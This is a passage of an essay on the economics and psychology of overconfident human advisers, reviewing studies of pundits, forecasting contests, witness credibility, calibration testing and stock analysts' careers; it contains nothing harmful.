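Accuracy may have been even harder to measure. Smith and Wooten list six verified accounts that made 131 predictions in total. Only about 31% were right, although coin tosses should get about half right. Perhaps the accounts made the same wrong calls about the same few games, or perhaps the search patterns misread some of the tweets. Either way, a score based on 9 to 39 predictions is a poor measure of a forecaster's skill. A regression that uses a noisy measure usually underestimates how much the underlying quality matters,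 so audiences may care more about accuracy than the 3.5% figure suggests.

A regression on follower counts also cannot show that confident tweets attract followers. Most accounts had built their audiences over several years, whereas the predictions came from a few weeks in 2012. People with many followers may feel freer to make bold claims. A lively personality could lead someone both to use strong verbs and to become popular, and adjusting for age and activity would not remove this effect. To establish the cause, a researcher would need to vary how confidently otherwise similar accounts make predictions and compare how many followers they gain.

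Followers also differ from paying clients. Following someone is free, and a person can follow both a bold pundit and a careful one, whereas a client who hires one adviser usually turns the others away. More followers may eventually bring in more advertising or a better job, but a 17% increase in followers need not raise income by 17%.

The amateur results suggest that audiences themselves want confidence. The pattern was similar among amateurs, who had no producer or editor to please. Some may have been imitating the pundits they saw on television, but people still chose to follow them.

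### Are famous experts worse forecasters?

In *Expert political judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2006) studied people whose work involved forecasting politics and economics. About 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when the experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time.

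Experts who tended to weigh arguments "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). Neither relationship is strong. A correlation of 0.28 means that this style of thinking accounts for about 8% of the variation in prominence, so plenty of balanced thinkers must have been well known.

These two numbers also don't show how strongly prominence and overconfidence are correlated. If the two were related only through balanced thinking, the correlation would be about 0.37 × 0.28, or 0.10. It could be much higher or lower if other things also connect them. More directly, *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review of the book for The New Yorker, quotes Tetlock as saying that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked far from the limelight.

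One expert can be more overconfident than another without being right less often, like the bold stock adviser. But the stronger claim that famous experts are also less accurate has become popular. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”* quotes Menand saying that experts' guesses tend to be less reliable the better known they are.

Some of the book's results point towards the stronger claim. Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Overconfidence was therefore not the only weakness in hedgehogs' forecasts. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the media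 flock to pundits who project confidence and tell a powerful story, and that these pundits are on average much worse forecasters than more nuanced ones.

This makes it plausible that famous experts are less accurate on average, but that is an inference from the kind of expert the media prefer, and the correlations with balanced thinking are too weak to settle it. The publisher's description of the book only contrasts the signs of good judgement with the qualities that the media prize in pundits. The book's evidence does support the claim that experts in demand were more overconfident.

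Tetlock says causation between overconfidence and fame surely runs both ways, because overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also be more likely to seek attention. But in both examples, overconfidence leads to fame. Only the first, where the media choose the expert rather than the expert pursuing the media, requires anyone to prefer confidence. Causation in the other direction would mean that fame makes experts more confident, perhaps because people keep asking for their opinion.

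The experts in the study were anonymous, so they had little reason to exaggerate to impress an audience. Their overconfidence was probably sincere or habitual. This suggests that the media can fill up with overconfident people even if nobody deliberately exaggerates. A producer choosing between two sincere experts will get better television from the one who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia than from the one who explains why the status quo will probably continue.

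An audience that listens to several of these people may be better off than one that follows a single favourite. Collins notes that the hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average forecast, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly cancelled out. The hedgehogs' average beat about 95% of individual hedgehogs. Averaging helps only if the hedgehogs disagree with one another.

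### Contests that reward only the winner

Rewarding only the most accurate forecaster gives every forecaster a reason to exaggerate, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show mathematically in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Publicity can act as such a reward. The Wall Street Journal, for example, has typically written an article about the most accurate forecaster in its half-yearly economic survey. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that people find it easier to remember who came first than how large each forecaster's errors were.

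In their model, public information points to a value μ, and each forecaster also has a private signal s. The public information has precision ν and the private signal has precision τ, where a higher precision means smaller errors. The best estimate is a weighted average:

honest forecast = [τ / (τ + ν)] s + [ν / (τ + ν)] μ.

Suppose public information suggests economic growth of 2%, a forecaster's own data suggest 4%, and the two are equally precise. The honest forecast is 3%.

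Now suppose that many forecasters compete, and the closest one wins. Most forecasts will be fairly near 2%, so anyone who correctly predicts a more unusual outcome will share the prize with fewer people. The forecaster is most likely to be right at 3%, but going slightly higher hardly reduces that chance and immediately reduces the number of rivals. The forecaster therefore does best by predicting somewhat more than 3%.

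When all the forecasters reason like this, the weight that each gives to the private signal becomes

C = [√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ] / 2ν.

This weight is always larger than the honest one. With equal precisions it is about 0.62 instead of 0.50, so the forecaster predicts 3.24%. The average squared error rises by about 6%, which clients could easily miss.

The extreme forecast looks just like overconfidence, because a forecaster who sincerely thought their own data were 1.6 times as precise as the public information would also predict 3.24%. Exaggeration also looks like overconfidence in the probability contests LeCompte describes.

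The size of the exaggeration depends on how much forecasters know beyond what is public:

| Precision of private signal, compared with public information | Honest weight on the signal | Weight in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Nine times | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Forecasters with little private information give their own signal almost three times the weight it deserves, while those with excellent information hardly exaggerate. The model assumes that everyone in a given contest is equally well informed, so the table compares different contests and does not show that the worst forecasters within a contest exaggerate most. It does suggest that winner-take-all rewards will do the most damage in subjects where nobody can predict much.

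Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. Suppose that clients judge a forecaster's talent by how close the private signal was to the outcome, and infer the signal by assuming that the forecast was honest. The forecaster in the example has a signal of 4% but expects growth of 3%, and so wants clients to think the signal was 3%. The forecaster therefore predicts 2.5%, as an honest forecaster with a 3% signal would. Clients who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters then convey less of what they know, and in one equilibrium they say only whether the outcome will be high or low.

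This caution depends on forecasters knowing no more about their own talent than clients do. Forecasters who know they are talented have a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed people's honest forecasts tend to be further from the consensus. Clients can therefore treat distance from the consensus, like a confident tone, as a sign of talent, and less talented forecasters can copy it.

Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which high forecasts tend to turn out too high, and low ones too low, as their contest theory predicts. Sincere overconfidence would produce the same pattern, because forecasters who trust their own information too much stray too far from the consensus. The pattern is therefore evidence that forecasts are exaggerated, but it does not show that forecasters exaggerate to win.

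In principle, clients who know how a contest works can correct for its effect on forecasts. A client who knows the consensus and the weight C can work backwards from 3.24% to the private signal of 4%, and then to the honest forecast of 3%. Changing the reward would be simpler. If clients commit in advance to judging each forecaster only by the size of that person's own errors, regardless of how rivals do, the forecaster does best by saying 3%.

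## What happens when a confident adviser is shown to be wrong

An adviser who claims to be 95% sure but is right 70% of the time is wrong about three times in ten. Exaggerating confidence wins customers only as long as they don't notice the mistakes or don't mind them.

According to the calibration hypothesis, clients presume that a confident adviser is accurate until they can compare the adviser's confidence with the results. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney proposed this "presumption of calibration" in 2008. After the comparison, clients find an overconfident adviser less credible than one who made the same mistakes while sounding unsure. If clients instead use confidence as a mental shortcut, they may still prefer the confident adviser after seeing the record, as Price and Stone's students did.

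Bayes' rule shows why a mistake should hurt a confident adviser more. Suppose a client thinks that half of the advisers who claim 95% confidence are calibrated and the other half are right only 70% of the time. Calibrated advisers get 5% of these calls wrong and overconfident ones 30%, so a single mistake lowers the probability that the adviser is calibrated from 50% to 14%. A correct call raises it only to 58%. The adviser needs about six correct calls to make up for one mistake, which someone with a 30% error rate can't keep up for long.

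An adviser who says 70% loses less credibility after a mistake, because the client already expects some mistakes. If the client at first thinks the adviser is equally likely to be calibrated or just guessing, and so right half the time, one mistake lowers the client's estimate of the chance that the adviser is calibrated from 50% to 38%.

### Witnesses who make mistakes

Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie tested the idea on courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes both their experiments. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty. In half the versions, the witness made a mistake, claiming that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and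 a half earlier than the victim said.

Students found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one when the witness made no mistake, but less credible when the witness made one. An uncertain prosecution witness who made a mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none, though with only about 12 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

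In the other experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. After that, they believed the unconfident one more. The mistakes did not concern the accident, so participants must have been judging how far to trust each witness in general.

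MacCoun and colleagues also had people choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident, and found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choice. They concluded that a person's credibility depends on whether their beliefs were justified. If so, an adviser with a good excuse might remain credible after a confident mistake. For example, an analyst who recommended a company later found to have fraudulent accounts could say that anyone would have been fooled.

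*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study in which people at first preferred overconfident job applicants to modest ones. After learning that the overconfident applicants had exaggerated a crucial skill, people rejected them in favor of modest applicants who were no more skilled.

Comparing confidence with results takes attention. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011), adults and children aged five and six heard from two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. According to *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, one witness was confident both times, while the other was confident when right and unsure when wrong. Both then made further claims with confidence. Adults believed the witness who had been unsure when wrong. Children believed the one who had always been confident, and so did adults who had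 to do a second task at the same time. A busy client may therefore notice an adviser's mistake without connecting it to how sure the adviser had sounded.

All these participants learned about the mistakes without having to look for them. Jurors are in a similar position because the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to point out a witness's errors, but most clients have nobody to point out their adviser's errors.

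### When clients have to pay to check

Sah and colleagues varied how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. Their participants estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. For each photograph, participants divided 100% probability among 14 ten-pound ranges between 90 and 230 pounds. An adviser then named one range and said how likely it was to be correct, and participants could revise their estimates. The researchers told participants that the adviser had seen a full-body picture, so they had good reason to listen. More accurate estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes, up to two tickets per photograph.

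The researchers wrote the advice themselves so they could set confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unsure advisers 30%. Half of the advisers in each group were right about all five photographs for which they stated their confidence, and the other half were wrong about all five by 20 to 40 pounds.

In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They then saw five more, with advice that was always correct but came without stated confidence or feedback. Participants still relied less on advisers who had been wrong earlier.

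The second study, with 377 participants, used five photographs and three conditions. Some participants learned for free how far off the adviser had been each time, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph.

Participants with free feedback rated their advisers' credibility as follows:

| | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
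| Always wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |

Confident advisers who were wrong got the lowest ratings, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis also implies that people should mark down advisers who are right but claim to be only 30% sure, since their confidence is badly off too. The small difference in the top row could be due to chance. In the first study, people did rate the accurate but unsure adviser lower, at 3.67 against 4.00, though that is a small drop for understating confidence by 70 percentage points.

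The ratings also differ from what people did with the advice. The next table shows the weight of advice, averaged over accurate and inaccurate advisers.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Costs one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, the difference in the weight participants gave to confident and unsure advisers was small enough to be chance. Accuracy mattered much more, with an average weight of 0.82 for advisers who were right and 0.53 for those who were wrong. Being wrong damaged confident advisers' reputations more than unsure advisers', but there was no clear sign that people followed them less. A weight of 0.53 is still a lot for someone who is always wrong. The average includes the first photograph, when nobody had seen a mistake yet, and participants may have kept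 hoping that the full-body picture would help.

Without feedback, participants moved almost all the way to a confident adviser's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their ratings of the advisers were more guarded. They rated confident advisers 3.54 and unsure ones 3.20, while participants who knew their confident adviser was right gave a rating of 4.41. Sah and colleagues conclude that the presumption of calibration is only partial. It was more complete in participants' behavior than in their ratings, since a confident and accurate adviser had about as much influence without feedback (0.89) as with it (0.84).

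The condition in which feedback cost a ticket is the closest to an ordinary market, where clients can usually find out how an adviser has done with some effort. In this condition, 53% of participants with an unsure adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Participants with an unsure adviser checked an average of 1.58 of the five photographs, while those with a confident adviser checked 0.63, so about 87% of the confident advisers' answers went unchecked.

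Confidence made clients less likely to check whether the adviser was right. This matters more than its effect on ratings, because the protection the calibration hypothesis describes depends on clients seeing the mistakes. A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two advisers are always wrong, one confident and one unsure. Suppose also that clients who check rate them as participants with free feedback did, and that clients who don't check rate them as participants with no feedback did. If 35% of clients check the confident adviser and 53% check the unsure one, the confident adviser averages 3.14 and the unsure one 3.08. If 53% checked both, the confident adviser would average 2.93, below the unsure one.

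In the experiment, confidence had no clear effect on ratings when feedback cost a ticket. People who didn't buy feedback gave their advisers low ratings, whether or not the advice was right. But they still followed confident advisers much more than unsure ones, with a weight of advice of 0.83 compared with 0.42. Among people who bought feedback, the two weights were almost identical, at 0.67 and 0.68. People chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with, and the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

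A client's real uncertainty is whether the adviser is calibrated, and a confident claim is the best one to check to find out. In the earlier example, a mistake on a 95% call was six times as likely to come from an overconfident adviser as from a calibrated one. Someone might still check an unsure adviser first, because a client who presumes calibration expects a 95% claim to be right and sees little to learn from checking it.

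Participants may have had good reason to check so rarely. Checking cost a ticket, which was half of the most they could earn on a photograph, and the feedback came after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. With only five photographs, they had little time to recover the cost. Someone choosing an adviser for ten years has far more to gain from checking. But the price and the number of photographs were the same for everyone, so they don't explain why participants checked confident advisers less.

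These experiments also help explain why Price and Stone found that people preferred an overconfident adviser even when they could see the results. Sah and colleagues point out that Price and Stone's students made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake. The overconfidence was also much milder. Both stock advisers were right 18 times out of 24, and the overconfident one added 15 percentage points to the other's probabilities. Such an adviser is much harder to catch than one who says 95% and is wrong five times in a row, and may get most of the benefit of exaggerating with little of the risk.

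### Confidence that an adviser can deny

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore reported in 2013 that overconfident people could keep their standing after everyone had seen how badly they did. Their three studies, summarised by Tenney and colleagues, measured or manipulated overconfidence in groups. Confident people gained higher status at first. When the others received clear, objective information about everyone's performance, the overconfident members' status did not fall below that of members who had judged themselves accurately.

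This seems to contradict the witness studies. Tenney and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2013 paper, noticed that the witnesses said how sure they were, while people in the groups mostly showed confidence through tone of voice and posture and seldom stated it. Someone who never claimed to be sure of a particular answer has plausible deniability when it turns out to be wrong.

To test this explanation, the researchers had 444 people recruited online choose a partner for a task of recognising emotions in photographs of faces. The partner's score would affect the participant's chance of winning $50. The two candidates had already done a practice round. Some participants read what the candidates said about their own performance. The confident one claimed to have done better than the vast majority of people, and the cautious one thought they had probably scored below average. Other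 participants watched videos of about 30 seconds in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. The confident one spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly.

Participants chose a partner, learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again. The researchers repeated the experiment with female candidates, and then with 256 student participants, some of whom met the candidates in person. In the student version, both candidates had average scores.

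| Experiment | How the candidate showed confidence | Chose the confident candidate before seeing the scores | Chose the confident candidate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Written claim | 68% | 40% |
| Men | Manner on video | 69% | 67% |
| Women | Written claim | 69% | 38% |
| Women | Manner on video | 71% | 66% |
| Men, with students | Written claim | 60% | 37% |
| Men, with students | Manner in person | 66% | 65% |

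Candidates who expressed confidence in words lost their advantage when the scores came out, and about six in ten people then chose the cautious candidate. Candidates who showed confidence only in their manner kept almost all of their advantage.

Confident candidates still lost standing when their poor results were revealed. In the first experiment, participants rated how much they wanted to work with each candidate on a six-point scale. The rating of the confident man on video fell from 4.12 to 2.82 when participants saw his score. He stayed ahead only because the cautious man's rating also fell, from 3.07 to 2.45. Both men had equally poor scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would choose a confident candidate who scored badly over a cautious one who scored well. Participants might have preferred a third candidate with a good score to either man.

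The comparison also mixes a difference in form with a difference in subject, because the written claims were about the task, while the men in the videos talked about where they came from. Perhaps people find a confident manner so attractive that they forgive poor results. Tenney and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which everyone watched the same videos of men tapping answers on a tablet, one nodding and moving fluently, the other hesitating. They told half the participants that the men were doing the emotion task, and the other half that the men were rating products online.

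Among the 536 participants in the analysis, 83% of those who thought they were watching the emotion task first chose the confident man. After seeing that both men had scored poorly, only 47% did. Among those who thought he was rating products, the share fell from 77% to 63%. The men behaved exactly the same in both cases, which suggests that a confident manner becomes risky when people can tie it to something the person then gets wrong.

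The researchers also tested the denials directly with 462 participants. After the scores came out, both candidates said they had expected this result and had never been confident in their ability. Participants rated how believable and trustworthy the confident candidate was, again out of six. He scored 3.63 if he had only acted confidently and 2.33 if he had put his confidence in writing.

A final experiment used advisers instead of partners. The 302 participants played managers who watched two employees recommend business decisions in five-second videos. The confident adviser sounded sure of two recommendations, and the cautious one sounded sure of only one. Each was right once and wrong once. When participants heard the recommendations, 62% expected the cautious adviser to be right about a further decision. This rose to 68% when the advisers also stated their confidence in writing. When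 participants watched the videos without sound, 57% favoured the confident adviser.

The participants who watched in silence still took the confident adviser's manner to mean that he was surer of his decisions than the cautious one was, rating them 4.91 and 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6. But they didn't hold that manner against him as much when a decision failed.

This plausibly explains the difference between the witness studies and the group studies, though Tenney and colleagues did not repeat the group studies with stated confidence. Status in a group may also depend on things that have little to do with accuracy, such as who is willing to speak first.

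Many verbal claims are easy to deny later, while some gestures, such as a nod in answer to a direct question, are hard to deny. Sah and colleagues note that consultants' predictions are often too vague, too heavily qualified or too far in the future to check, whereas a weather forecaster's are not. An adviser who says "this is a very strong company" in a firm voice hasn't said what the share price will do, or by when. Participants in the weight-guessing study received a number and a ten-pound range every time, which made exaggeration unusually easy to expose.

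Advisers who expect clients to check their claims can therefore protect themselves in two ways. They can state lower probabilities, as the calibration hypothesis would suggest, or they can keep sounding confident but stop giving probabilities. The second option gives clients less to act on, and a client who looks only for false claims will find nothing wrong.

### Learning how much to discount

If an adviser does give numbers, a client with a long record of the adviser's past advice could correct for exaggeration and still use the advice. For example, if the adviser is right 70% of the time when saying 85%, the client can treat 85% as 70%. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, call the corrected figure recalibrated confidence, meaning the probability that the adviser is right given what the adviser said.

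An experiment with 60 participants recruited online tested whether people make this correction. In each of 120 trials, participants watched two fictitious advisers guess whether an alien was in the left or right picture and mark their confidence on a slider. Participants then saw the correct answer. Every 30 trials, they also saw each adviser's average confidence and number of correct answers. They then placed 60 bets of their own without seeing the pictures, using only the answers and confidence of the two advisers, who always disagreed.

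In the main comparison, both advisers were equally accurate. One was calibrated, and the other understated or overstated their confidence by about 15 percentage points. Suppose the calibrated adviser says "left" with 80% confidence and the underconfident one says "right" with 75%. The underconfident adviser is correct about 90% of the time when saying 75%, so "right" is more likely to be the correct answer.

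Participants should have preferred the underconfident adviser unless the calibrated one was at least 15 points surer, but on average they preferred the calibrated adviser even when that adviser was about four points less sure. They should have followed the overconfident adviser only when that adviser was at least 15 points surer than the calibrated one, but the average lead they required was close to zero. It was as if they took both advisers' confidence at face value, though individuals varied widely.

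Participants paid attention to the advisers' accuracy. When two advisers were equally confident overall but one was more accurate, participants followed the more accurate one unless the other was about 13 points more confident, which is close to the ideal threshold of 15. When asked whom they would like to work with in future, 90% chose the more accurate adviser. When the advisers were equally accurate, 77% chose the calibrated adviser over the underconfident one, and 60% chose the overconfident adviser over the calibrated one, though the 60% result could be due to chance.

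People can therefore learn from experience which advisers are right more often without learning how much to discount what each one says. In a market, this learning would protect clients from incompetent advisers better than from overconfident ones. An honest adviser would gain no advantage over an equally accurate rival who overstates their confidence by 15 points, and one who understates their confidence would lose business.

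Stanciu and Fiser give a reason why Sah and colleagues found that calibration affected ratings but not the weight of advice. The advisers in Sah and colleagues' study were always right or always wrong, so once participants knew which kind they had, the stated confidence could not improve their estimates. Confidence was useful in the alien task, but people still failed to correct it. However, nobody in that task had a reason to exaggerate, and participants might have been more suspicious of advisers competing for their business.

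Participants' confidence followed that of the adviser they chose, and the other adviser's disagreement made almost no difference. If two calibrated advisers judge independently, and one says "left" with 85% confidence while the other says "right" with 80%, the probability of "left" is only about 59%. Someone who ignores the disagreement will be nearly as sure as the first adviser, and may pass that confidence on to the next person who asks.

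### Judging an adviser by agreement

Clients who never learn whether advice was right can still compare it with their own opinions. Pescetelli and colleagues found that people without feedback judge advisers by whether the advisers agree with them, and give agreement more weight when they are confident in their own view.

This is a reasonable method under some conditions. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the client is right with probability c and the adviser with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

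ca + (1 − c)(1 − a) = 1/2 + (2c − 1)(2a − 1)/2.

If a client is 90% sure of their answers, they will agree on 74% of questions with an expert who is right 80% of the time, and on 54% with a novice who is right 55% of the time. If the client is only 60% sure, the figures are 56% and 51%, which makes the expert and the novice much harder to tell apart. Clients are therefore right to pay most attention to the questions they are surest about, provided their confidence is well founded.

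Judging advisers by how often they agree with the client can favour the worse adviser when the client is wrong more often than right. On questions where a client feels sure but is right only 40% of the time, the client will agree with the expert on 44% of them and with the novice on 49%. The method also fails when the client's and adviser's mistakes are not independent. If both read the same newsletter, they will tend to agree whether or not it is right, and an adviser who has found out what a client thinks can repeat it.

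Even when the mistakes are independent, agreement is weak evidence of an adviser's accuracy when the client doesn't understand the subject. If the client is only guessing, c is 50%, and the client will agree with the expert and the novice equally often.

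## Whether performance records discipline professional forecasters

Clients who can't judge advice themselves may be able to use records kept by others. Rating firms, employers and researchers score forecasters, and looking up a score takes much less effort than checking every claim. A record's usefulness depends on how many forecasts it contains and what the client wants to know.

### How long a record has to be

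Suppose an adviser claims 90% confidence in every forecast but is right 75% of the time. A client wants a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated adviser only 5% of the time and catches this one 80% of the time. If the adviser claims probability p and is right with probability r, the normal approximation gives the number of forecasts the client needs:

n = {[1.645√(p(1 − p)) + 0.842√(r(1 − r))] / (p − r)}².

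Here n is about 33. A calibrated adviser would get about 30 right, and the overconfident one about 25. The client should doubt the 90% claim if 26 or fewer are right.

Finding out which of two advisers is more accurate takes much longer. If they are right with probabilities r₁ and r₂, the client needs this many forecasts from each:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)².

| What the client wants to detect | Forecasts needed |
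|---|---|
| An adviser who claims 90% is right 75% of the time | about 33 |
| An adviser who claims 90% is right 85% of the time | about 250 |
| One adviser is right 80% of the time, another 70% | about 230 from each |
| One adviser is right 75% of the time, another 70% | about 980 from each |

Large overconfidence shows up in a forecaster's record sooner than small differences in skill do. Even when the gap is five percentage points in both cases, comparing two advisers takes about four times as many forecasts from each as checking one adviser's claim of 90% confidence. This is partly because luck affects both advisers' records, whereas the claimed 90% is a fixed number.

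Someone who makes one forecast a day will make 33 in about a month and 980 in under three years. At ten forecasts a year, it takes more than three years to reach 33 and 98 years to reach 980.

These figures hold only if every forecast has a number and a deadline, and the record includes every forecast. An adviser who is right 30 times out of 40 can delete seven of the ten misses and show a record of 30 out of 33, or 91%. The forecasts must also be independent. If an adviser recommends 33 shares and the whole market then rises, the client has learned little more than from one good call.

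### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A long and complete record can still mislead a client who looks only at calibration. Where it rains on half of all days, anyone can be calibrated by saying 50% every morning. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, including how often it rains, can be practically certain of becoming calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

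The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time. One method is to pick at random between two neighbouring numbers when the lower has been too low and the higher too high. Suppose it has rained on 34% of the days when the forecaster said 30%, and on 36% of the days when the forecaster said 40%. Rain worsens the record at 30% if the forecaster picked 30%, and improves the record at 40% if the forecaster picked 40%. A dry day does the opposite. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average, so the errors shrink relative to the growing number of forecasts.

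Where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is well calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart (2022) use this example in *Calibeating*. They split the Brier score into a penalty for poor calibration and a penalty for giving the same forecast on days that turn out differently.

| Forecast | Calibration penalty | Penalty for not telling days apart | Brier score |
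|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% on wet days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A client who chose by calibration alone would prefer the last forecaster to the second, who knows exactly which days will be wet. The client could easily correct the second forecaster's error after noticing that it always rains when the forecast is 75%. Foster and Hart prove that this kind of correction works in general. If the client replaces each forecast with how often it has rained after that forecast so far, then over a long record the client's Brier score falls by at least the calibration penalty. No similar correction can improve a forecast of 50% every day. Foster and Hart conclude that clients should test expertise with the Brier score rather than calibration alone.

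An adviser who says 95% and is right 70% of the time still fails the calibration test. Ignorant forecasters can pass by giving probabilities that match how often events happen, but this usually means giving up the appearance of certainty. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that when the process being forecast has stable long-run patterns, experts can pass while hiding what they know, by making their forecasts less spread out than the true probabilities. They can't pass if they exaggerate what they know by making their forecasts more spread out.

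Forecasters can profit by hiding what they know. Suppose a broker knows that half of a set of shares each have a 90% chance of rising and the other half each have a 50% chance. Clients buy any share they are told has at least a 70% chance. An honest broker would sell only the better half, but one who says 70% for every share would sell them all and still have a perfectly calibrated record, because on average 70% of the shares rise.

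Clients can still take calibrated forecasts at face value. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that people who act on such forecasts could not have done better, in the long run, by systematically reading the numbers differently. A client who treats a calibrated 70% as 70% is making the best use of that forecast, even if a better forecaster would have given a more useful one.

A client who wants to screen out ignorant advisers needs a different test. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, consider a client who pays an adviser for a theory but penalizes them if it fails. The penalty won't deter an ignorant adviser who can be sure of passing. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that nobody can be sure of passing without knowledge, but it requires the adviser to state in advance what they would forecast after every possible sequence of events, including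 those that never happen, and few clients could ask for that.

Comparing advisers is more practical. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks each adviser's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. In the rain example, it always rains when one forecaster says 100% and the other says 50%, so the second fails. An informed adviser is certain to pass in the long run, but an ignorant one will rarely pass when tested alongside an informed one. Clients therefore benefit from asking several advisers the same questions, even if they plan to hire only one.

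### Stock analysts and their employers

Stock analysts at brokerage houses predict companies' earnings per share, and anyone can compare the prediction with the figure the company later reports. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) used the forecasts of about 12,000 analysts at 600 American brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000 to test whether accuracy helped their careers.

The researchers had no data on pay, so they used moves between employers instead. They treated the ten brokerages with the most star analysts in an annual magazine poll as high-status and the rest as low-status. To measure accuracy, they ranked the analysts who covered the same company in the same year, converted each rank to a score from 0 to 100, and averaged each analyst's scores over three years. They counted an analyst as optimistic if many of the analyst's forecasts were higher than the average of other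 analysts' forecasts for the same company.

| | Yearly chance of moving down from a high-status house | Yearly chance of moving up to a high-status house |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| Least accurate tenth | 62% more likely | 52% less likely |
| Most accurate tenth | 32% less likely (could be chance) | 41% more likely |
| Most optimistic tenth, at equal accuracy | 38% less likely | 90% more likely |

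The percentages in the lower rows are relative to the average, so even the most optimistic analysts at low-status houses had only about a 5% chance of moving up in any year. But accuracy relative to others who covered the same companies clearly mattered, while the size of an analyst's errors had no clear effect. This makes sense because some companies are much harder to predict than others.

Optimism also helped when accuracy was equal. Hong and Kubik think this is because optimistic analysts promote shares, which brings in trading commissions and work for the house's investment bankers. The results for underwriting fit this explanation. A house that underwrites a company manages its first sale of shares to the public and wants the price to be high. For analysts who covered no companies that their own house had recently underwritten, being in the least accurate tenth raised the yearly chance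 of moving down by about six percentage points. The increase was about two points smaller if recently underwritten companies made up five percentage points more of an analyst's list. Optimism also protected analysts more when these companies made up more of their list. Both differences were significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence is weaker than for the main results.

Accuracy mattered less during the stock market boom. Being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's chance of moving down by 8.1 percentage points before 1996, but by about 4.6 points from 1996 to 2000. Poor accuracy also hurt star analysts less, raising their chance of moving down by about 1.6 points, compared with 5.2 points for other analysts. Perhaps well-known analysts bring in business that their employers don't want to lose over a few bad forecasts.

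Hong and Kubik's study measures optimism rather than confidence, so it doesn't show that brokerage houses rewarded overconfidence. An analyst who predicts earnings of $2.10 a share when others say $2.00 counts as optimistic, even if she privately thinks the number could easily be wrong. Another who is certain of $1.90 doesn't, though he may be much more overconfident. Earnings forecasts without probabilities couldn't have revealed overconfidence directly. Hong and Kubik also cite their earlier work with Solomon, which found that young analysts were more likely than older ones to leave the profession after making bold forecasts, meaning forecasts far from the consensus. Boldness also differs from confidence, but this finding would be surprising if employers simply rewarded analysts for sounding sure.

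The study shows that an employer can have an analyst's complete record and still reward something other than accuracy. The investors who read the forecasts wanted accuracy, but the analysts' promotions depended on brokerage houses, which also earned money when investors bought shares.

### Mutual funds and lucky winners

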